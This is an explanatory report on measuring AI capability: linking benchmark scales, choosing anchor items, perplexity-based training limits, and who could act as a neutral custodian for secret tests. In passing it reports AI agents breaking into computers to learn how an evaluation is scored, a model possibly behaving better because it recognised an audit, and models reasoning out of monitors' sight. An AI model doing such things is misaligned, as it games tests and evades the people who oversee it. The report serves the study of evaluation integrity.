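The index still works without the two models because Epoch AI has their old scores. Outsiders can't run new tests on them, and would learn little if they could. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and the same slope as WeirdML, the formula predicts scores of about 6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23 per cent for GPT-5. With ARC-AGI's steeper slope, it predicts less than 0.1 per cent and about 4 per cent. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on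 tests this hard would fall in that range. New benchmarks therefore connect to Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly through a series of intermediate models.

### How errors grow beyond the fixed points

The gap between the two fixed models sets the size of an ECI point. In the raw units of the original paper, they are at 1.81 and 2.65, so a model at 3.05 scores:

130 + 20 × (3.05 − 1.81) / 0.84 ≈ 159.5

If a refit puts GPT-5 at 2.61 and leaves the other two models unchanged, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrinks to 0.80 and the third model scores 161.0. GPT-5 still scores 150 by definition, so revising its capability changes only other models' scores. If the refit had instead raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.04, the third model would have scored 160.0. An error in the upper fixed point therefore affects frontier models' scores more than an error in the lower one.

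The published intervals also widen with distance. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5. Some of this may be because the two models have different numbers of informative scores.

Errors also build up when each test is linked only to the one before. If every link has an independent standard uncertainty of 0.1 logits, the total is 0.2 logits after four links and 0.3 after nine, because the variances of independent errors add. A bias in the same direction at every link grows faster. If leaks make the shared items 0.05 logits easier at each link, nine links add 0.45 logits. Exam boards can limit this *accumulated linking error* by linking each new test to several older ones.

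Links are also weak when the two sides share few scores. A profile of Epoch AI on Hugo Bowne's website describes a version of the ECI that Anthropic built for its own use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The two indices use the same method, but they are not directly comparable because few scores connect Anthropic's benchmarks to Epoch AI's.

### Anchor items and two ways to calibrate

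Exam boards usually link a new test to an old one by repeating some of the old questions. A common rule of thumb is that these anchor items should make up at least a fifth of the test and cover the same topics as the whole test, in the same proportions.

An exam board also has to check whether the anchors have changed. Suppose nine of ten anchors keep their difficulties relative to each other, while the tenth now looks 1.5 logits easier. Using all ten would overestimate every candidate's ability by about 0.15 logits, so the board drops the tenth. The check works only if most anchors are unchanged. If nine had leaked, the one secure item would appear to have become harder, and the board would drop its only good anchor.

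The board must then decide whether to keep the old values. In *fixed calibration*, it keeps the difficulties of the old items and estimates only those of the new ones. Published scores stay the same, but old errors remain, and an unnoticed change in an anchor distorts the estimates for the new items. In *joint calibration*, the board re-estimates everything from all the data. This uses the data more fully and can correct old errors, but it changes published values. The ECI uses joint calibration. The adaptive safety tests described earlier, which place new items with a panel of nine frozen models, use fixed calibration.

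### Does the search for anchors find the right items?

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A mathematics problem about baseball, for example, may be harder for pupils who don't know the game. DIF between last year's and this year's candidates is item drift.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used this method on AI models, with languages as the groups. They put 315 requests from a set meant to provoke harmful answers to 61 configurations of 16 models, ten times in each of ten languages. They modelled the probability of a safe response as:

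P = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety, δ is its adjustment for the language, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the language's overall difficulty, and τ is the extra difficulty of that request in that language (the DIF). As before, α is the discrimination. Adding 1 to Swahili's γ and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ changes no prediction, so the data can't separate γ from τ without anchor requests whose τ is close to zero.

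To find anchors, Zhang and colleagues first removed requests that almost always or almost never got a safe response. They then ranked the rest by Lord's chi-square, a statistic that compares an item's parameters in two groups. In its simplest form, using difficulty alone, it is:

χ² = (b₁ − b₂)² / (u₁² + u₂²)

If an item's estimated difficulty is 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.1, the value is 8.0. If the item were equally hard in both groups, chance would produce a value above 3.84 one time in twenty. Zhang and colleagues kept as anchors the 40 requests with the lowest average values across languages. The traditional method, which repeatedly removes suspect items and retests the rest, had left them with no anchors because it required a request to behave the same way in all ten languages.

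The analysis helped Zhang and colleagues find six severe mistranslations among the requests with the largest shifts, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". But the anchors weren't perfectly stable. A second statistical test, which compared models with the same total score, flagged the average anchor in three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the average rejected candidate.

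They also ran the search on simulated data where they knew which requests had shifted. The table shows the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that were wrong, averaged over 300 simulations. Choosing anchors at random would give a percentage close to the one in the first column.

| Requests that shifted | Half harder, half easier | All harder | Mixed as in the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
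| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

The search worked well when the shifts balanced out, but it did worse than random selection when half the requests had shifted in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results in the last column are weaker evidence, because the simulated shifts came from estimates that already depended on the anchors they had chosen.

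Drift over time probably resembles the "all harder" column in reverse, since leaks and better tools nearly always make items easier. A custodian who relied on statistics alone might find good anchors while few items had leaked, but choose mostly leaked ones once leaks were widespread. Reserve items that no developer has received would be safer anchors. But sending them to closed models exposes them, so each set could support only a few links.

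The choice of reference group also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, the models' ranks stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.88. But any two of these analyses agreed on only about 55 of the 100 requests with the largest shifts. Changing the reference group may therefore affect model rankings less than judgements about individual items.

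### Resetting the scale

The SAT is a precedent for resetting a scale openly. In 1941, the College Board set the average at 500 for a group of candidates, and it linked later tests to that scale. By the early 1990s, the average had fallen to about 425 on the verbal section and 475 in mathematics, partly because a wider range of students took the test. In 1995, the board reset both averages to about 500 for a recent group and published tables for converting old scores. Old verbal scores of 730 and above all became 800, so the converted scores no longer distinguished between the strongest candidates.

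A scale based on the average of a group also moves when the group changes. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) built such scales for AI models from two versions of a Hugging Face leaderboard. The first had 3,792 models and the second 1,543, each with scores on six benchmarks. The leaderboard took a simple average of these scores, but Federiakin estimated an underlying ability and gave more weight to the benchmarks most sensitive to it. The estimates used benchmark averages because Federiakin judged there were too few models to fit every question separately.

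On each scale, the scores of that scale's own group of models have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1.0 means something different on each. If stronger models joined the group and the analysis were repeated, a frozen model's score would fall. The method also gives every model on a scale the same uncertainty. Federiakin notes that item response models generally show more uncertainty at the extremes, where the best AI models are.

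Soon after the launch, Epoch AI said its "rough plan" was to try to keep the values of 130 and 150 as it added benchmarks. It also planned to let users choose their own benchmarks and see the index under different rebasings. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that it may revisit the two fixed points as new models and benchmarks arrive.

That "rough plan" was a reply to a reader who objected that the index left out models from before 2023, so nobody could see how well it would work once current benchmarks saturated. Epoch AI answered that the index already included many old benchmarks and that it left out older models because their data were sparse. By December 2025, Epoch AI had extended the index back to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, with a score of 104. The interval for that score, 82 to 110, is too wide to offer much reassurance about future extensions.

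Rebasing would also change rules of thumb stated in ECI points. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. If a new pair of fixed points made each ECI point 5 per cent smaller, the same doubling would take about 5.26 points.

Freezing the whole scale, including its benchmarks, would avoid these revisions but make it harder to tell the best models apart. On ARC-AGI, the expected scores of Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, and GPT-6 Astra, at 169, would be 99.8 and 99.3 per cent. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 170, they would be 70 and 45 per cent. Adding that benchmark would make the two models easier to tell apart again, but a joint refit would then change older models' values.

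A custodian could publish a frozen scale with its year in the name, a current refit, and a table for converting between them. Anyone choosing between two new models would use the refit, but a legal threshold would need the frozen scale. If a law applied to models above 160, the model in the worked example would be exempt at 159.5 and covered at 161.0, even though only the estimate for GPT-5 had changed.

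## Could a fixed body of text serve as a common reference?

A refit can change a model's ECI even when the model hasn't changed. How well a model predicts a fixed text, by contrast, depends only on the model, the text and the measuring procedure. The result is also in bits, a unit that doesn't depend on any set of test questions. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and to set shared limits on them.

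### From probabilities to perplexity

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model*. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, largely through *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

To find out how well a base model predicts, an evaluator gives it text that it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The *loss*, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

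L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. *Perplexity* is e^L, so developers also call the loss log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.80:

L = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) / 3 = 0.767

perplexity = e^0.767 = 2.15

On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction and better compression. A program can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so these three tokens would take about 3.3 bits.

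Loss has no equivalent of a perfect score at which the best models cluster. It does have a floor above zero, because no text is fully predictable, but nobody knows exactly where that floor is.

### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training better compressors of text, and that other techniques mostly make use of the result. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they show competitors where the company stands. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

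Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects today's methods of checking models' behaviour to work less well by then. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

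The first limit could be close. OpenAI's newest internal model has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange between the two companies. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

According to the same report, Pachocki chose perplexity because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and may give warning of abilities that nobody is testing yet. Developers can also measure it before RL begins. It has an advantage, too, over training computation, which California and New York use to decide which models their AI laws cover. Their threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train.

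### Kaplan's reply

Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with figures from his own company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from RL. Kaplan shows this by comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic introduced this version in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives Kaplan's figures as 机器之心 reports them.

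| Model | Loss (on its developer's own text) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

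Anthropic calculates this index itself, mostly from internal benchmarks, and it tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. That could affect comparisons between the companies, but it could hardly affect the contrast between GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI gives o3 a similar score, 147.1, on the public index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Those two models are 27 points apart on the public index.

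Averaging the loss over a whole text can also hide a large gain on the tokens that matter. If a model's probability for the right answer to a question rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 0.59. If only one token in a thousand improves this much, the average loss falls by 0.0006.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can change the loss without changing the finished model much. It can alter how quickly training slows down at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. A worse loss does the developer almost no harm, because customers don't choose a model for its loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or report false results.

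Very little tampering would be enough to make a model look worse. A token to which the model gives a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum. If one token in 700 had a probability that low, the loss would rise by about 0.02, and a model at 0.69 would appear to be at 0.71. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

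As a third drawback, Kaplan expects developers to respond to a limit by applying heavier RL to smaller base models or moving some text prediction into the RL stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because RL can amplify any flaw in the rewards. In Anthropic's automated audit of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was worst in the model with the weakest base, Claude Haiku 5.5 (3.19), and mildest in the model with the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2 (2.67).

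Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit. Better base models can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another point from Anthropic's reply, that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

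### How much capability rises at a fixed perplexity

How much a limit on loss would slow progress depends on how fast models improve by other means. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that rate from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted a linear formula to predict the finished model's ECI from that loss and the release date.

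At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52 per cent (interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models as a group. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models.

Ivanov isn't sure that it carries over, especially under a cap, when developers would put all their effort into the methods still open to them. Progress at a fixed loss could then speed up, and the cap would slow overall progress less. The 6.9 points may also include less useful improvement, because the release date stands in for everything that changed over the period apart from the base model's loss, including any extra practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. The estimate is still consistent with Kaplan's figures in that a large part of recent progress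 doesn't show up in the loss.

### Two companies, two texts

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so the losses of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show that Claude is far better at predicting text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that only the slopes of the two loss curves can be compared.

The units differ too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. One splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80, and the other splits it into 400 tokens and has a loss of 0.50. Both totals come to 200, so the models predict the text equally well. Dividing by the length of the text removes the difference:

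bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models get 0.29 bits per byte. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment isn't hard. But it is unlikely to close the whole gap, because that would require Claude to use more than three times as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra for the same text. Anthropic's test code is probably also easier to predict.

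Even the slopes must be compared with care. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's fell by 0.042 over nearly the same period, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's absolute fall was more than three times as large, but the percentage falls were similar, at 15.6% and 15.1%. Percentages would be the right comparison if the two companies' measurements differed only in their tokens. If the texts also have different loss floors, neither comparison is quite right.

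OpenAI's own series may not be consistent either. Mowshowitz reports a concern that it doesn't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden steepening is a measurement artefact, partly because newer models have trained on more code. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Ivanov got much the same result with web text as with code, which is somewhat reassuring, at least for open models.

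Loss is easier to interpret in controlled conditions. Du and colleagues (2024) studied how it relates to performance on 12 tasks in models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They used the same training text, tokenization and architecture for every model, whereas competing companies share none of these.

### What a shared text would need

A common text would remove the largest of these differences. The procedure would still have to specify bits per byte as the unit, how the text is encoded as bytes, and how much preceding text the model sees, since more context makes the next token easier to predict.

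The text would have to be secret to make it harder for developers to manipulate their results. A developer that wants to look capable could train on the text, while one that wants to stay under a limit could make its model predict the text badly, which is much easier if the developer knows what the text contains. Using a company's own code as the text would not prevent that company from doing either, because it already has the code.

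The text would also have to be new to every model. Ivanov ensured this by using recent text, but once that text has been public for a year, the next models may have trained on it. Replacing the text would then shift the scale. If the average loss varies between files with a standard deviation of 0.3, two texts of 400 files each will differ by about 0.02 by chance, as much as the width of Pachocki's window.

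A custodian could correct for this by running frozen base models on both texts, but those models' training data would not cover recent events or new programming tools. The new text would be harder for them than for current models, so the correction would be too large. Old documents that nobody has put online would avoid the problem, if a custodian could find enough of them.

Access is probably the hardest requirement. RL changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, so the evaluator needs the base model, but developers of closed models normally offer only the finished one. Either the evaluator gives the text to the developer, so it is no longer secret, or the evaluator works with some of the developer's most valuable files. The evaluator would also need proof that the base model is the one behind the finished product, and a rule for when pretraining ends. Otherwise, a developer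 could measure an earlier, weaker version.

A neutral body would have to run the test. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Such evaluators could run a secret text through a base model without the text or the model leaving the lab.

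Nobody seems to have formally proposed a shared text of this kind. Mowshowitz calls on all developers to publish their perplexity, ideally in a form that allows comparison. Ivanov's collection comes closest, with fresh text and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Copyright prevents Ivanov from publishing the text, though other researchers can request it. Anyone who collects it again may not get identical data.

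Meanwhile, the companies could link their private texts as evaluators can link two secret tests. Each would run the same few open base models on its own held-out code and publish the results in bits per byte. The open models' scores would show how much easier one company's code is to predict than the other's, without either company sharing its text. A comparison between the companies' own models would still favour any company whose models had trained on other parts of its codebase, since they would already have learned its patterns.

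## Who could keep the reference models and secret questions?

A shared text for measuring perplexity, a secret item bank and a reference model would all need a neutral custodian, but they require different amounts of trust. Other laboratories can check a frozen open-weight model themselves, so they would soon catch a careless custodian. If the custodian closed, they could carry on with their own copies. With a secret item bank, outsiders can't see whether the custodian has stored the questions safely, shown them to a favoured developer or written them badly.

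### What a custodian needs

A custodian has to be independent of the developers whose models it tests. A contract that gives one developer early access to the questions or a say in what the custodian may publish can compromise that independence as much as ownership or funding can.

Security depends partly on people. Employees may leave for a developer, and experts who wrote questions for the custodian may sell similar ones elsewhere. The custodian also has to keep its secrets from the models under test, because agents may break into computers to learn how an evaluation is scored, as METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

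If an expert-written item costs $1,000 to write and check, the 800 new items a year needed by the bank described earlier would cost $800,000 a year, before the custodian paid for staff or computers. The custodian would need people who can calibrate items and people who can run large models properly, and few organisations employ both.

A custodian with no right to test closed models can test them only if their developers agree. A developer could submit only the models it expected to do well, or stop cooperating after a bad result.

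The last requirement is continuity. NIST could follow its oyster tissue for 19 years because one institution kept both the samples and the records. A custodian of AI reference models and secret questions would have to continue through changes of government, the end of grants, and developers' decisions to retire the models that define a scale.

Some of these requirements conflict. An organisation close to the developers can get money, skilled staff and access more easily, but will find it harder to stay independent.

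### Measurement institutes

National measurement institutes have the longest record of keeping references. In July, NIST (2026) set out a road map for its closed testbed, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations supply original datasets that nobody else can get, with a task for each. NIST will publish each model's scores with the dataset, the task, the metric and the uncertainty, which is more than most benchmark reports include.

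The programme is still very small. It began with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny structures that can trap single electrons), genomic data and events in video, and results from one model. NIST plans to expand in four phases and eventually run hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. In its *AITE FAQ*, NIST also warns against expecting a model's results on the current tasks to hold for new ones.

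A reference model would be easy to add. NIST could keep its first model unchanged and run it again whenever it altered a test.

Closed models are harder because participation is voluntary and a developer that submits a model has to let NIST hold it. NIST promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret enough to classify. That may satisfy a university, but a company whose weights cost a lot to train will probably want stronger protection.

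The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has similar strengths. It maintains the country's measurement standards, compares them with those of other countries, and doesn't sell AI models. It doesn't appear to keep a secret bank of questions for language models, so it would have to build or borrow much of the AI expertise. Its skills are better suited to keeping the reference models than the secret questions, because it already assigns values from several laboratories' results and publishes the uncertainty.

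Both institutes answer to governments. NPL is state-owned, and NIST belongs to the US Commerce Department. This protects them from financial pressure from developers but not from political pressure.

### Government AI institutes

NIST also houses a separate centre that tests advanced models for national security risks. It began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the centre had recently changed its name again. NIST's page on the centre's duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its current name.

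CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and it works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, so it is a natural keeper for questions too dangerous to publish. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, though. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A Chinese or European developer could reasonably doubt CAISI's neutrality, however good its measurements were.

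A custodian has good reason to withhold its questions, but it may also withhold the procedure for using them, which it has much less reason to do. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued to see documents about the US government's voluntary framework for testing AI models. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September.

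The EU comes closer to a right of access. Under its code of practice, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A developer can decline to follow the code, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Testing a model through its developer's service would still reveal the questions to the developer.

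An international network would depend less on any one government. Several members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science (NAAIMES) have already tested the same model together and traced the differences in their scores. Each member could keep its own bank of secret questions and link it to the others through shared frozen models, so a leak in one country would leave the other banks intact. However, the network has no laboratory of its own, and its members have unequal access to closed models.

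### Contractors and industry bodies

Governments can also hire a company to build secret tests. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services, released DualChem on 28 October 2026. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and NIST's centre announced in February 2025.

DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either honest researchers or people trying to do harm. A request for help purifying a compound, for example, may come from a student or a poisoner. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) says that government experts helped set the scope and question categories, chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop.

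Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50 per cent accuracy; the best scored about 67 per cent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on such tasks alone and about 48 per cent with a model's help. The models often identified a question as dual-use and still answered it. With 600 questions, the standard uncertainty of a score near 50 per cent is about 2 points, so the test is large enough to separate the best models from the average ones.

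Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the team had to make sure the models had never seen the test and that the data stayed held out. Both conditions held before the first evaluation. But if Scale then tested closed models through their developers' ordinary services, each developer has received the questions.

DualChem shows that a contractor can supply expertise that a government lacks, but Scale would be a poor long-term custodian. It sells training data to the companies it would be judging, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by taking sole possession of the questions once Scale had finished writing them, although Scale's staff would still remember some of them.

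MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, spreads the conflict of interest across many companies. Its members include competing developers such as Google and Meta, so none of them controls it, though all of them may prefer an easy test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside suppliers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and that MLCommons didn't share them widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards. MLCommons also keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed.

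### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI has the skills for the job, but the history of its FrontierMath benchmark shows that a custodian can lose trust without any evidence of cheating.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI launched FrontierMath as a set of unpublished problems and didn't say that OpenAI had funded it. |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent, when earlier models had managed about 2. Epoch AI added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. |
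| January 2025 | After complaints that contributors hadn't known, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and measured about 10 per cent. |

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in January that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

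The gap between 25 and 10 per cent doesn't show that OpenAI broke its word. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI may have used a stronger set-up and more computation, and that OpenAI used 180 problems while Epoch AI used a different selection of 290. The public version of o3 also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. But OpenAI had announced a striking result on a test that it had paid for and could read, and nobody outside the two organisations had known about the arrangement when the test came out.

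Epoch AI promised to tell contributors at the outset who was paying, how the problems would be used and who would see them. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, and later kept a similar holdout of 20 problems in a harder tier.

A 50-problem holdout is a weak check. If a model solves about 25 per cent of the problems, the difference between its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 has a standard uncertainty of about 6.7 points, so only a gap of more than 13 points would stand out from chance. A developer that has the questions can also pay mathematicians to solve them. A custodian in Epoch AI's position would do better to keep possession and ownership of the questions and refuse any contract that limits what it can disclose.

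That is easier for an organization with other income. Few charities will pay for hundreds of research-level problems, while OpenAI could afford them and had a use for them.

### Developers as custodians

Developers have the money, the staff and the models. The developer of a closed reference model may be the only body able to keep the weights, unless it agrees to deposit a copy elsewhere. It could keep them honestly at little risk to itself, and other laboratories could periodically check the model against its published scores.

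A developer that kept the secret questions, however, would control the test of its own models, and its competitors would have no reason to accept the results. They would also have to give a rival their models, or at least their scores.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. Such access would help a custodian test unreleased or internal models, but the custodian would still depend on the company's goodwill, because the company can decide what the evaluators see and when they have to leave.

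### Who pays and who appoints

Much of the conflict over independence comes from letting a developer choose and pay its own evaluator. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) that the US government set up a clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the whole system, so an auditor's income wouldn't depend on pleasing the company it audited.

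The proposal concerns auditors rather than item banks, but a clearinghouse could use both kinds of reference. It could give every applicant the same frozen model and accredit only those that reproduced the model's assigned value. It could also lend the same secret questions to every accredited firm, so that a developer's score didn't depend on which firm it was assigned. But more firms would then see the questions, and any firm could leak them.

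Companies can opt out of the clearinghouse, which is its weak point. If the developers with the most to hide stay away, the clearinghouse loses their fees and can't test their models. Enterprise customers or insurers might press them to join, as The Decoder suggests for AI audits in general, but a law requiring it would be more dependable.

Garcia and Siegel Singh also doubt that federal agencies can do the testing themselves. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise, and that Congress should therefore have agencies oversee private auditors. Their worry about political influence over a custodian is fair, but it applies to the clearinghouse too, since a government body would choose who may audit whom.

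Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund outside government, run by an independent nonprofit with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would pay only assessors with sound security and a record of probing AI systems for weaknesses. The plan is modeled on the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially ran on behalf of the contributors.

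The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded research centre to provide skill and continuity. The centre could recruit from the same pool of people as industry while staying free of commercial interests, and its work would include developing evaluation methods and benchmarks. It would still depend on the government for its budget.

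No candidate meets every requirement, so it makes sense to divide the work. Measurement institutes could keep the frozen models and publish their assigned values, because their experience is most useful there and other laboratories can check the values. Several separate bodies could keep the secret questions, each in its own field, with government institutes keeping the dangerous ones. A pooled fund could pay for new questions. This arrangement would not let a custodian test a closed model without showing its developer the questions, a problem that a recent pilot set out to solve.

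### A test that neither side can read

In August 2026, Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method removes the usual choice between revealing the questions and handing over the model. Trask and colleagues know of no case of a developer giving an outside evaluator readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

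The pilot used a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the company that runs the machine. The chip manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. The chip also creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so a technician who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

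The software inside the enclave might still copy the hidden data out, so the enclave produces an *attestation*, a signed report containing hashes of the software it has loaded. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it, so the report covers the whole chain. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected and trusts. It also sends a fresh random number that must appear in the report, which stops anyone from replaying an old report.

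Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave at a cloud company and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both parties ask for the attestation and check it.
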